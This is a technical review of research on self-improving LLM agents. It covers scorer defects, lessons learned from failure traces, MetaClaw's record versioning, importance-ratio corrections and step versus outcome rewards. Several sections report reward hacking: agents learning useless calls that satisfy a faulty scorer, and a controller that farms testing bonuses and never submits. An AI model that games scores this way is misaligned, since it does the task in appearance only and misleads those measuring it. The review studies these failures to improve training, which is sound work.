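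A larger study of the same 9-billion-parameter model, *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (Jin, Du and colleagues, 2026), shows that a note can sometimes raise a score while teaching the model little. The study tested an 18-word, human-written instruction to answer from the supplied text in as few words as possible. The instruction raised the score on a reading test by 66.2 points with a minimal harness, but by only 2.2 points with a harness that specified the answer format and fed back errors. Without the instruction, 96.1% of the model's answers already contained the correct text, but the scorer rejected full sentences.

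### How a faulty scorer corrupts the lessons

According to *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026), BFCL checks a turn by comparing the agent's work with a reference solution. The visible state of each service has to match, and every result that the reference calls returned has to appear somewhere among the agent's results so far.

For example, a user might ask to see a file called `notes.txt`, and the reference solution lists the folder and then opens the file. An agent that opens the file directly gives the user what they asked for but fails because its results don't include the folder listing, while an agent that first lists the folder for no reason passes.

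Suppose a self-improving agent learns from this failure. The writer compares the failed trace with a successful one and writes "WHEN asked to open a file THEN list the folder first". The development set uses the same scorer, so the score goes up and the loop keeps the lesson. The lesson would also pass a gate, as well as a held-out test whose items had the same defect. The agent has learned to make a useless call, and every later lesson starts from that behaviour.

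Faulty scoring can also suppress good lessons. BFCL scripts the user's messages, so nobody answers if the agent asks a question. An agent that asks and waits fails any turn where the reference makes a call. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) found that on turns where BFCL deliberately withholds something the agent needs, the benchmark doesn't score whether the agent asks or guesses. It checked those turns for eight days before its maintainers removed the check. Training a loop on these scores would do little to teach it when to ask. The trial used only the versions of BFCL in which the agent has all the information.

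Mitra and Saluja had two model-based reviewers label every gate and held-out item before anyone saw the results. The reviewers read only the benchmark's material, not the agent's runs, and called an item defective if a natural response would clearly get the wrong verdict. They judged 146 of the 240 held-out items (60.8%) and 42 of the 60 gate items defective. In almost all of these, the scorer would mark a correct response as wrong.

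The reviewers agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But two models can share the same mistake, so human checks are useful. An earlier review by the research organisation Epoch AI, which Mitra and Saluja cite, found defects that changed the score in 8 of 15 sampled items. Three annotators for *Forethought* (2026) spent about 89 hours on failed runs and also found that BFCL rejected functionally correct ones. No one independently audited their corrections, and the annotators may have helped develop the system under test.

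Removing the defective items changes the results considerably. The table shows each note's gain over the standard harness. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming each item counts equally.

| Note | All 240 items | 94 clean items | 146 defective items (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pwd` lesson | −0.3 | −6.0 | about +3 |
| Eight trace lessons | +0.5 | −6.2 | about +5 |
| Neutral note | +4.5 | +3.4 | about +5 |

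Both sets of learned lessons appear to have helped where the scorer was wrong and hurt where it was right, as would be expected if they taught the agent to satisfy the scorer. The `pwd` lesson could work this way, since an extra call rarely does harm and sometimes returns a result that the reference solution also has. However, the evidence is weak, because the intervals on the clean items are about 12 to 14 points wide for the lessons and neither loss is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

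Official scores remained the primary result, as registered, and the audited scores appear beside them. This order matters because researchers who look for defects after seeing which items their method failed will tend to find them in those items.

The problem also occurs outside BFCL. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) found that an exact-match scorer ranked a 32-billion-parameter model below an 8-billion-parameter one from the same family. Asked which of two bands formed first, the larger model answered "Marcy Playground was formed first," but the scorer accepted only the name. The ranking reversed once Kim and colleagues accepted correct answers inside longer sentences.

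### Fixing a failure and learning from it

The lack of improvement on new tasks fits with other studies. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues collected tasks that each model had failed three times in a row. Agents then worked through these tasks and learned only from their failures, using one of three methods that update memories, written skills or harness guidance. The tests covered ten models and four environments: simulated households, customer service, websites and online shopping.

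After each update, the agents retried the tasks that had prompted it. They now solved some of them, for example between 3.5% and 15.4% of those on the websites. On new tasks, most scores stayed flat or fell, and extending one environment to 800 tasks didn't help. There were exceptions, such as a 27-billion-parameter model that improved from 21.6% to 32.2% on the shopping tasks.

Many of the lessons were wrong. In one household task, an agent had to examine a statue under a desk lamp. It searched ten drawers, found the statue on a shelf, left it there to look for the lamp, and ran out of steps. In the lesson it stored, the agent recommended the exhaustive search as a successful strategy. Annotators reviewed updates like this one and found that agents had blamed the wrong cause in 25% to 53% of them, depending on the model, method and environment.

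Some of this comes from the experiment's design, because Zhao and colleagues hid the verdicts from the agents and didn't tell them they were learning only from failures. An agent that knew it had failed would have less reason to praise its own search. Revealing the official feedback, including which requirements the agent hadn't met, improved results on new tasks, but the improvement was limited.

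Correct lessons didn't transfer well either. Zhao and colleagues kept only the entries that people had verified and tested them in five combinations of model, method and environment. In all five, the agents solved slightly more of the tasks they had previously failed. On new tasks, four of the five did no better than the same agent without notes, because the lessons were tied to particular steps of the original task.

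Learning from successful runs produced larger gains on new tasks. Successes are worth logging in as much detail as failures, since a failed run shows what to avoid but may not contain a procedure that works. The comparison is not entirely fair, however, because the successful runs came from tasks that the model had already solved in all three attempts, so the agents were also learning from different and easier tasks.

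Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, found a similar gap with much stronger models. They evolved harnesses for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the command-line benchmark that Meta-Harness used. The improver had access to traces and test results from 45 tasks, and they used another ten to choose which harness to keep. On the remaining 34, average success was 63.2% both before and after evolution. With so few tasks, the evaluation could have missed a real gain of a few points.

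Wang and colleagues also tested whether evolving the harness beats trying again. With the tests available to pick out successes, five independent attempts with the original harness solved 82.0% of tasks at least once. Five rounds of harness evolution solved 79.0%, so evolution showed no advantage. They emphasise a much larger gap, 82.0% against 69.7%, but that comparison is less fair because the 69.7% counts single attempts, while the 82.0% uses the tests to choose the best of five.

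Scores can also rise because a lesson reflects a quirk of the data. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, a skill distilled from traces raised scores by 6.6 points on the 53 multiple-choice maths questions that shared a recurring correct option, but lowered them by 4.9 points on the other 71. The overall change was nearly zero, which hid both the shortcut and the losses.

A lesson can also fail when the model changes. A skill that Jin and colleagues optimised for the 9-billion-parameter model cut a stronger model's score on a question-answering test from 62.0% to 13.6%. The right answer still appeared in 74.1% of the stronger model's responses, but the skill made the model fill the answer field with working notes. Each recorded lesson should therefore name the model it was tested on.

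### Does this conflict with the large effect in Meta-Harness?

Removing traces lowered Meta-Harness's median accuracy by 15 points, almost four times the effect that Mitra and Saluja found. The controls don't explain the difference, because the comparison group in both experiments also searched and kept its best candidates. Both experiments therefore measured what traces add to a search.

As with *SelfSearch*, the test data probably explains part of the difference, because the 4.0 points come from sealed cases. The Meta-Harness improver also had more to discover, because nobody had given it the rules behind the answers. It had more ways to act on what it found, because it could rewrite the code that chose which examples the model saw. Mitra and Saluja's writer could only add text to a prompt, for a much smaller model that already got 70% of decisions right.

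Kim and colleagues help clarify what the Meta-Harness gains consist of. They distinguish elicitation, where a harness makes an agent more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes solve, from expansion, where the agent solves tasks it couldn't solve before. They measure this with pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts. Elicitation raises pass@1 but has little effect on pass@k when k is large.

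They ran Meta-Harness on the same three classification datasets with a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B. On the criminal charge data, single-attempt accuracy rose by 25.1 points. But when allowed 64 attempts per case, the original harness solved 53 of 100 cases and the optimised one solved 56. The optimised harness solved seven cases that the original didn't, and failed on four that the original solved. Most of the improvement therefore came from eliciting answers the model could already produce, at least on the dataset where Meta-Harness had its largest advantage.

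Elicitation helps anyone who needs the right answer on the first try. For a self-improving agent, though, it matters more that elicitation brings few new successes to learn from. The optimised harness also transferred badly to three new datasets, where its solve rate within 64 attempts was 6 to 11 points lower than the original's. One cause was a prompt that allowed several labels per case. This suited criminal charges, but the harness also used it for bank enquiries, which have exactly one correct label.

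Expansion does happen when the harness controls what information the agent can reach. On one question about the producer of the film *Blow Out*, the original harness repeated the question as its second search query and never found the right page in 128 attempts. The optimised harness searched for the person it had just identified and answered correctly 122 times. The failed traces would show both the repeated query and the missing page.

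Wang and colleagues' large gains also came from interactive tasks. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar visual games, letting Claude Opus 4.8 revise its harness during play raised its score from 43.3 to 77.5. The agent was adapting to the game it was playing, so this shows that records can help with the current task but doesn't show that the lessons carry over to others.

A lesson seems to help on other tasks when the same mistake keeps happening. In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026) optimised separate parts of the prompt for a 7-billion-parameter agent. In simulated households, rules for monitoring its own actions raised success on held-out tasks from 64.2% to 76.1%. The rules covered mistakes that recur across these tasks, such as repeating an action that had no effect or trying to take something from a closed container. A second run with twice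 the budget reached only 72.4%, and that gain wasn't statistically significant. On shopping tasks, the same method found no rule worth keeping.

A lesson drawn from failure traces can eliminate an error and still not matter, perhaps because the error is rare. The mistake that Mitra and Saluja's notes eliminated occurred about once in every 76 conversations in ordinary use. Designers could count how often each error occurs in ordinary use before writing lessons to prevent it.

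## MetaClaw: which records stay valid after the agent changes

Most of the agents described so far changed only their notes or harness code. An agent that also retrains its weights has an extra problem, because its notes may change after it records a run but before it trains on that record. In *MetaClaw*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a system that changes both its notes and its weights, and they propose a simple rule for which records to discard. The system improved one model considerably on their benchmark, but they didn't test how much the rule contributed.

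### Fast rules and slow training

MetaClaw works with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs commands and connects to messaging apps. When the agent fails at tasks, a separate language model reads the failures and writes short rules, such as "back up a file before changing it." MetaClaw adds the relevant rules to the agent's prompt, so they apply from the next task onwards.

The rule writer gets much less than a full trace. Its prompt holds up to six failures, with the last 600 characters of each conversation and the first 500 characters of the agent's response. That is enough to identify a wrong date format, but probably not a cause many steps earlier.

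Weight training is slower. A judge model scores the agent's responses, and reinforcement learning uses the scores to adjust a small set of added weights. Loading the new weights interrupts the agent, so MetaClaw trains only when the user seems to be away: during set sleeping hours, after 30 minutes without keyboard or mouse input, or during a meeting in the user's Google Calendar.

### Why an old failure can mislead training

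Suppose the agent overwrites a project file one morning without making a backup, and scores 0. By lunchtime MetaClaw has added a rule about backups, and the agent follows it. If that night's training uses the morning's record, it penalises the model for a mistake the rule already prevents.

MetaClaw avoids this with a counter called the skill generation, which goes up by one whenever the rules change:

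1. The system stamps each record with the current generation, g.
2. Failures go to the rule writer, and all other records go into a training buffer.
3. Once enough failures have built up, the rule writer adds new rules, and the system deletes every record stamped g or lower from the buffer.
4. The counter moves to g + 1, and training can use only records from then on.

The developers added this separation in version 0.3, four days after the first release, according to the project's code page, aiming-lab's *MetaClaw* (2026).

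It isn't clear how much harm the old records would do. The agent had no backup rule on Monday and did fail, so its score was correct. Training on that record might just teach the model to make backups without being told, which would be redundant but harmless. The harm would be greater if a new rule reversed an old one, because training on the old records would then reward the wrong behaviour.

Deleting everything also means that a new rule about dates removes good records of unrelated work. If the rules change often, the buffer may rarely fill up. Xia and colleagues are inconsistent about this, because they describe a buffer that spans several generations of rules, but their deletion step would leave only records from the current generation.

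The published procedure has two other gaps. It doesn't stamp records with the version of the weights or clear the buffer after training, so some records can come from an older model. It also sends every failure to the rule writer, which leaves only the more successful runs for training. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) warns that selecting finished runs by their reward can bias training, because the remaining runs no longer represent what the agent does.

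### The benchmark and the missing comparison

Xia and colleagues built a benchmark of 934 questions over 44 simulated workdays. Part I has 346 questions over 30 days, and Part II has 588 over 14 days. Some questions are multiple choice, and others ask the agent to create or edit a file, which an automatic checker inspects. Part II gradually introduces five unstated conventions, such as a timestamp format and a file-naming scheme, which the agent has to learn from feedback.

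| Agent | Part I accuracy | Part I files passed | Part II accuracy | Part II files passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.1% | 14.7% | 44.9% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.2 with rules | 44.0% | 17.1% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 21.4% | 2.0% | 21.1% | 18.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5 with rules | 28.3% | 2.0% | 26.9% | 33.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 with rules and training | 40.6% | 16.5% | 39.6% | 51.9% |

Rules and training together nearly doubled Kimi-K2.5's accuracy, bringing it close to plain GPT-5.2 on Part I. Rules alone didn't help it pass any more of the Part I file tasks. In one of these, the agent had to add a four-field entry to a deployment log. A rule specified the timestamp format, but the agent still left out the list of changes. After training, it filled in all four fields.

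Comparing the last two rows shows what training added to the rules. Xia and colleagues didn't run training without rules. They also didn't run the full system without the deletion step, so their results provide no evidence that separating old records from new ones helped. Running the full system with and without deletion would test this.

The size of the gains may also be specific to this benchmark, as Xia and colleagues acknowledge. They wrote the tasks themselves, and a few conventions recur day after day, which suits a system that learns rules. They report one result per condition, with no range across repeated runs.

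### What each record needs to carry

A single counter covers only one kind of change, so each record needs separate version numbers for the model, prompt, notes, tools and scorer. The old versions also have to remain available so that people can check what a version number referred to. The system in *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (2026) keeps every old version of a skill on disk, although the agent loads only the latest.

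Some systems update the weights partway through a run. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) describes one that records the model version for every token and the probability the model gave that token.

Records for training should also keep the exact tokens. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that converting saved text back into tokens can split one run into several training examples. That run may then count for more than the others.

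### How the importance ratio corrects for new weights

On-policy data comes from the same version of the agent that is being trained. Once the weights change, older records become off-policy, or stale. They contain too many of the actions that the old model preferred, and the importance ratio corrects for this:

r = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

Here π is the probability that a model takes action a in situation s, which includes everything in its prompt.

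Suppose the old model overwrote files without a backup 50% of the time, and the new model does so 10% of the time. The ratio for overwriting without a backup is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The probability of making a backup first has risen from 0.5 to 0.9, so its ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8.

Now take 100 records from the old model: 50 overwrites that scored 0 and 50 backups that scored 1. Their plain average is 0.5, but the new model would average 0.9. Weighting each record by its ratio gives the right answer:

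(50 × 0.2 × 0 + 50 × 1.8 × 1) / 100 = 0.9

The old model's probability of taking each action cancels out, leaving the action weighted by how often the new model takes it. This works only if the old model sometimes took every action the new model might take, because weighting can't recover the result of an action the old model never took.

The correction is unstable for long outputs because the ratio for a whole output is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the new model makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely, the product is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, and that one record would far outweigh the rest. Many methods therefore weight each token separately, which is more stable but doesn't correct for how likely the new model was to produce the tokens before it.

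They also limit the effect of extreme ratios. PPO, a widely used training method, stops lowering the probability of a badly scored action once the ratio falls below a limit such as 0.8, so the old overwrites, with a ratio of 0.2, would have no further effect.

The agent should save each token's probability when it generates the token, because recomputing it later can give a different number. Training systems usually generate text with one program and update the weights with another, and small numerical differences between the two add up. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that, with identical weights, the average gap between the two programs' probabilities was small, but it could reach 1.0 for extreme tokens, meaning that one program computed a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0.

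Guan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL*, therefore split the ratio into two factors. Suppose the generating program recorded 0.50, the training program gives 0.48 with the same old weights, and the new weights give 0.10. Then:

0.10/0.50 = (0.48/0.50) × (0.10/0.48) ≈ 0.96 × 0.21

The first factor measures the mismatch between the programs, and the second measures how far the model has changed. Separating them lets a designer set a strict limit on numerical errors and a looser one on learning. But computing the middle number, 0.48, requires the old weights, which a system that trains continuously may already have discarded.

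Guan and colleagues compared training with saved copies of the old weights against training with a later version in their place. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the saved copies raised success from 64.0% to 66.2% on τ²-bench's retail tasks and from 19.6% to 27.3% on VitaBench's delivery tasks. The copies took up 40 gigabytes, while a running average of recent weights took up 7.9 gigabytes and scored 65.7% and 25.9%, respectively. Approximate records may therefore be good enough in practice.

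Some methods don't need old probabilities. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) proposes limiting updates using only the current model's probabilities. It also points out that when a system uses each batch for a single update, the ratio of current to old probabilities is always 1, so limits based on it have no effect. Saving the old probabilities still seems worthwhile because they take little space and keep other methods available.

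Even with correction, old data gets less useful. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), accuracy fell for every algorithm tested as the number of updates per batch rose from 4 to 16. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) tested a much higher level of reuse, 1,024. With loose limits on the ratio, the model learned well at first, but training later collapsed. The alternative is to collect fresh data often, as Cursor does for its coding agent, with a training cycle of about five hours.

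### What the ratio cannot repair

Suppose the team in the backup example starts using version control, which keeps old copies of files automatically. Backup files are now clutter, so the team changes the checker to reject them. Overwriting a file then scores 1, and making a backup scores 0.

The new model still makes backups 90% of the time, so its true average score is now 0.1. The weighted average of the old records is still 0.9, because the ratio changes how much each record counts but not the score in it. Training on these records would push the model further towards making backups, which the team no longer wants.

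What a team can do with old records depends on what has changed:

| What changed | What to do with old records |
|---|---|
| Weights | Apply the importance ratio, and drop very old records |
| Scorer | Score the saved outputs again with the new scorer |
| Tools or environment | Run the affected tasks again, because the same action may now have a different result |
| Prompt or notes | Apply the ratio if the same action would still earn the same score; otherwise rescore or rerun |

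Reweighting can account for changed notes because they are part of the situation s, so training can calculate the new probability with the new note in the prompt. If the backup rule makes overwriting very rare, Monday's failure gets a ratio close to zero and has little effect on training. MetaClaw could in principle have reweighted its old records this way, but deleting them is simpler and doesn't require checking whether the scores still apply.

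### Logging every change to the agent

Version stamps depend on developers remembering to update them. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a system that records each change to the agent as an event in the log. Software engineers call this approach event sourcing. The system can only add events to the log, and it computes the agent's current state by applying them in order, as a bank can compute a balance from a list of transactions.

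Each event has an identifier, a type, a timestamp, its content, its source and, if there is one, a reference to the earlier event that triggered it. New rules, tool calls and model responses are all events. Readers of the log can therefore see which rules applied at any step and where those rules came from. Some published runs of self-modifying agents lack this information.

This allows three operations:

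- **Replay** rebuilds a run from its log. The system stores each model response under a hash, a short fingerprint of the full request. When the same request comes up again, it reuses the stored response without calling the model.
- **Branching** copies a run up to a chosen event and continues with different settings. If a developer changes a setting at step 150 of a 200-step run, the first 149 steps cost no new model calls.
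- **Rollback** returns the agent to its state before a change.

The hash covers the prompt, the model's name and the tool definitions. If a new rule changes a prompt, the hash no longer matches and the system makes a fresh call, so it can detect which model calls a change affects. The hash doesn't include the scorer, so a designer would have to log the scorer's version separately.

Nakajima suggests that a self-improving agent could test a proposed change by branching, running both versions, and comparing the results. He didn't build or test such an agent, and he reports no gains on any task. His demonstration is a 671-event investment research run that uses stored responses throughout.

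Chance variation would affect this comparison too, so it would need several branches with the change and several without it. A branch that starts halfway through a run can't show how the new rule would have affected the first half.

Nakajima's follow-up, *Replay Is a Family of Assertions* (2026), sets out where branching is safe. It examines all 317,296 points at which 5,540 recorded runs could branch. The log was enough to rebuild the agent's state at every one of them, but continuing from there is harder:

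- 36,251 points (11%) fall after a model request but before any response, so a branch can't safely continue.
- 120,969 points (38%) are safe only if the branch reuses the stored responses and doesn't repeat the calls.
- The remaining half come before any model call, where there is little to go wrong.

All 121 branches in the dataset started before any model call, so they don't test the harder cases, where a branch starts after one. In a separate test with a simulated model, a branch reused a stored response without making a second call.

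Rollback has a similar limit, because it restores the agent but not the outside world. If an agent emails a customer on Tuesday and a developer rolls it back to Monday, the customer still has the email. Unless the restored agent can see a record of that email, it may send it again.

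## How records become scores for single steps and whole runs

Even with a complete log, it can be hard to tell which step made a run fail. This is called the credit assignment problem. In *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems*, Fang, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that fails at step 15 because of a decision at step 3. As in the billing example, a final score of 0 doesn't show which step caused the failure.

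When an agent improves by rewriting its notes, a language model can read the trace and identify the faulty decision. Fang and colleagues use a model to separate the immediate cause of a failure from its root cause. If a checkout fails because there is no payment method, the root cause may be that the agent never checked for one. Their system turns these findings into tips for later runs. It raised one measure of success on held-out tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, by up to 14.3 points, although finding root causes is only one part of the system.

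For weight training, a scorer has to turn the trace into a reward for the whole run, for each step, or both.

### What training can learn from final scores

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, can assign some credit using final scores alone. The model attempts the same task several times, and each run i gets an advantage, which measures how well it did compared with the group:

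Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here Rᵢ is the run's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes every output in a run more likely if the run's advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose two of four runs pass and get a reward of 1, while the other two fail and get 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the passing runs score +1 and the failing runs score −1 after normalization. If all four runs opened the right file, training raises the probability of that decision twice and lowers it twice, and the effects roughly cancel. If only the failing runs made the bad decision at step 3, training lowers the probability of that decision twice, even though nobody labelled it as a mistake.

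This takes many runs, because long runs differ in many ways and training also penalises harmless choices that happened to occur in the failures. It also takes some successes, because if all four runs fail, every score equals the mean and the group provides no training signal. If an agent succeeds 4% of the time, about 72% of groups of eight runs would contain no success (0.96⁸ ≈ 0.72).

### Three scorers on one run

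In an invented example, a clinic's program sends appointment reminders at the wrong hour. A coding agent tries to fix it in 15 steps:

- **Steps 1–2:** The agent searches the code and opens the right file. The file reads appointment times from a column called `start_utc`, which holds times in UTC, the international standard.
- **Step 3:** The agent overlooks the column name and decides that the times are local.
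- **Steps 4–6:** It edits the code to match.
- **Steps 7–9:** It writes three new tests, all based on the same mistake.
- **Steps 10–14:** It runs the tests twice and tidies the code. Every test passes.
- **Step 15:** It submits the fix, and the hidden tests fail.

The table compares a final test result, a reward for each step, and a model judge that reads the trace. The judge has two rows, one where it detects the mistake and one where it doesn't.

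| Scorer | Score for the run | Treatment of step 3 | Likely effect of training on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | 0 | Same as every other step | Discourages the whole run, including opening the right file |
| 0.1 for each new test and each test run | 0.5 | No reward or penalty | Encourages writing and running tests, even mistaken ones |
| Model judge that trusts the passing tests | 0.9 | Not mentioned | Encourages the whole run, including the mistake |
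| Model judge that notices the column name | 0.2 | Identified as the cause | Can discourage the mistake itself |

The hidden tests give an outcome reward, which depends only on the end result. The 0.1 bonuses are process rewards, which score intermediate steps and add up over the run. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes outcome rewards as easy to obtain when an automatic check exists, but sparse. Process rewards give more frequent feedback, but they are harder to collect and easier to hack if the designer specifies them badly. Early work on process rewards, such as *Let's Verify Step by Step*, dealt mostly with mathematics. That paper released PRM800K, a large set of labelled solution steps.

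An agent can also pass the final tests by a poor route. *AgentLens* (2026) calls this a lucky pass. It scores how a coding agent reached its result, using reference routes built from several passing solutions.

### Do step rewards work better than final scores?

The results are mixed, and the training settings can matter as much as the reward.

In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026), Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues trained two models as airline customer-service agents. The models trained on tasks from τ-bench and were tested on 50 different tasks from its successor, τ²-bench, with four attempts at each. The outcome reward was 1 if the airline's database ended up in the correct state.

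The first set of step rewards was based on intuition. A tool call earned 1.0 if it exactly matched one in the reference solution, 0.3 if it only looked something up, and 0.1 if it made some other change to the database. Errors and repeated calls incurred small penalties. Training with these rewards made both models worse.

| Training | 30-billion-parameter model | 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
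| None | 58.0% | 63.8% |
| Outcome reward, ordinary GRPO | 54.0% | Not reported |
| Outcome reward, multi-turn GRPO | 68.0% | 64.6% |
| Step rewards set by intuition | 54.0% | 57.3% |
| Calibrated step rewards | 69.5% | 66.7% |

Modecrua and colleagues examined 5,952 training runs to find out why. Lookups were equally common in passing and failing runs, so rewarding them didn't help separate the two. Changes to the database that weren't in the reference solution occurred almost entirely in failing runs (98.5%), yet they earned a reward.

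The way the rewards combined caused another problem. In a typical failing run, the final score contributed an advantage of about −0.87, which outweighed the +0.05 from a lookup. Training therefore discouraged lookups the agent needed, even though the bonus was meant to encourage them. The calibrated version gives lookups no reward, penalises changes that aren't in the reference solution, and reduces the weight of the final score.

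On the larger model, training with intuitive step rewards scored 14 points lower than training with outcome rewards, but Modecrua and colleagues estimate that a lower learning rate caused 70% of that gap. This leaves about 4 points for the rewards themselves. The two outcome-only versions also differed from each other by 14 points. One trained for 480 updates and the other for 60, and the smaller model's outcome-only results got much worse after about 70 updates.

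The benefit of calibration is also uncertain. On the larger model, the calibrated rewards beat the better outcome-only version by 1.5 points, or three attempts out of 200. On the smaller model, one calibrated version scored between 59.1% and 66.7%, and the table shows the top of that range. The method also needs a list of correct tool calls for every training task, which is rarely available in real work.

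Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, varied how often rewards arrived in TextWorld, a text adventure game. They used two reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and RLOO, to train a 7-billion-parameter model that succeeded 29% of the time before training.

| Average steps per reward | Success with PPO | Success with RLOO |
|---|---|---|
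| 10.2 (final result only) | 41% | 35% |
| 2.9 | 29% | 55% |
| 1.2 | 58% | 55% |

The most frequent rewards helped with both algorithms, but a reward every 2.9 steps raised RLOO to 55% and didn't improve PPO. There is only one figure per condition, so some of this may be chance. Still, the results suggest that a step reward that works with one training method may not work with another.

More detail in the final score can help too. On SWE-Gym, a set of real programming tasks, Wang and Ammanabrolu compared a reward of 1 for passing every test with a reward equal to the share of tests passed. The model trained with the all-or-nothing reward scored 4.2%, barely above the untrained model's 4%, while the one trained with the partial reward scored 22%. This would be expected from GRPO's arithmetic, because partial scores can differ between runs that all fail.

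However, the comparison may favour partial rewards. Wang and Ammanabrolu say that their SWE-Gym results are shares of tests passed, although the results table labels them success rates. If they are shares, the partial reward trained the agent on the same quantity that the evaluation measured, and the 22% refers to tests passed, not tasks completed. The evaluation also had only 25 tasks.

*Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) provides clearer support for step rewards. On search and game tasks, PPO with frequent rewards consistently beat PPO with final rewards alone, and it trained faster and more stably.

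Some methods add information about steps but keep the final result as the main objective. *RSPO* (2026) uses step rewards to find successful runs that the agent might otherwise never try, then trains on the final score. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) supplements test results with the model's own comparisons of how it behaved in different runs. This raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 32.1% to 34.7%. Replacing the comparisons with random scores gave 30.9%, so the comparisons probably contained useful information.

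An agent can also use step scores to choose actions while it works. *SWE-Shepherd* (2026) added a trained step scorer to a coding agent and tested it on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. With the scorer, the agent took 12.2 steps instead of 15.2, but solved 51 tasks instead of 57. The six-task difference could be chance, or it could mean that actions that look good on their own don't always lead to a correct fix.

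### A controller that learned to keep testing

A step reward failed completely in a 2026 course project at Stanford. Two students trained a controller with about 7,000 weights to direct a fixed 7-billion-parameter coding model. At each step, the controller chose one of eight actions, such as editing the code, writing a test, running the tests or submitting the program. A run could last up to 20 steps.

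In every version, the controller earned 1 for submitting a program that passed the visible tests. One version subtracted a penalty at the end for computing costs. Another added eight hand-designed step rewards and penalties to encourage careful checking, such as 0.05 for a valid new test and 0.02 for running the tests after an edit.

| Measure | With cost penalty | With step rewards |
|---|---|---|
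| Actions spent running tests | 8% | 31% |
| Actions spent submitting | 19% | 4% |
| Average steps per run | 5.2 | 14.5 |
| Held-out problems solved | 78.2% | 0% |

The students trained the step-reward version five times, and each time the final controller solved none of the problems. Four of the five controllers had solved 80% to 90% of a small sample of problems early in training, so they had learned the task and then stopped doing it. The final controllers probably never submitted anything, since a controller that chose its actions at random still solved 48% of the problems.

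A larger bonus makes the incentive easier to see. Suppose an agent earns 0.1 each time it runs the tests and 1 for submitting a correct fix, and a run can last 20 steps.

| Behaviour | Bonuses | Final reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit, test once, submit a correct fix | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Test 20 times, never submit | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Edit, test 18 times, submit a correct fix | 1.8 | 1 | 2.8 |

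After 12 test runs, a controller that fixes nothing has earned more than a controller that fixes the bug promptly. The best strategy is to waste 17 steps and then submit, but the controller may never discover it. If it has a working fix at step 3, submitting earns 1 and ends the run, while testing until step 20 earns 1.8. Training therefore makes the controller less likely to submit, and it may rarely try submitting by the time it reaches the last step.

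*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the general point that repeated bonuses can favour longer runs and delay their end. Giving each bonus only once stops it from accumulating, but can still change which behaviour scores best.

The students had already fixed the obvious loophole by rewarding only the first test run after each edit, but the controller still collapsed. They suspect it exploited the other bonuses. They also mention outcome gating, which gives step rewards only in runs that succeed. In the example above, gating would remove the reward for never submitting, but testing 18 times before submitting would still earn the highest reward.

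The experiment tested only one set of rewards and one very small controller, on 29 evaluation problems that the students also checked during training. None of the controllers was much use, because the coding model solved 79.3% of the problems in a single call without one. The experiment therefore shows how a step reward can fail, but not how often this happens with larger agents.

### Step rewards that cannot pay for a loop

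Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of step reward that removes the incentive to loop. The designer first chooses a potential function, Φ, which gives each state a number for how promising it looks. For a coding agent, this could be the share of tests that the current code passes. The reward for moving from state s to the next state s′ is:

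F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount γ (gamma) is a number above 0 and up to 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, all rewards count equally, and F is the change in potential.

Running the same tests again doesn't change the code, so Φ(s′) = Φ(s) and F = 0. The agent also can't profit by repeatedly breaking and repairing the code, because each break costs as much as the repair earns. Over a whole run, the potentials in the middle cancel:

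[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The total depends only on where the run starts and ends. Because different endings could still earn different totals, runs of limited length also need every final state to have a potential of zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains.

Here is an example with γ = 1, in which the code passes four of ten tests at the start:

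| Step | Φ before | Φ after | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Run them again | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Make a helpful edit | 0.4 | 0.9 | +0.5 |
| Undo it by mistake | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
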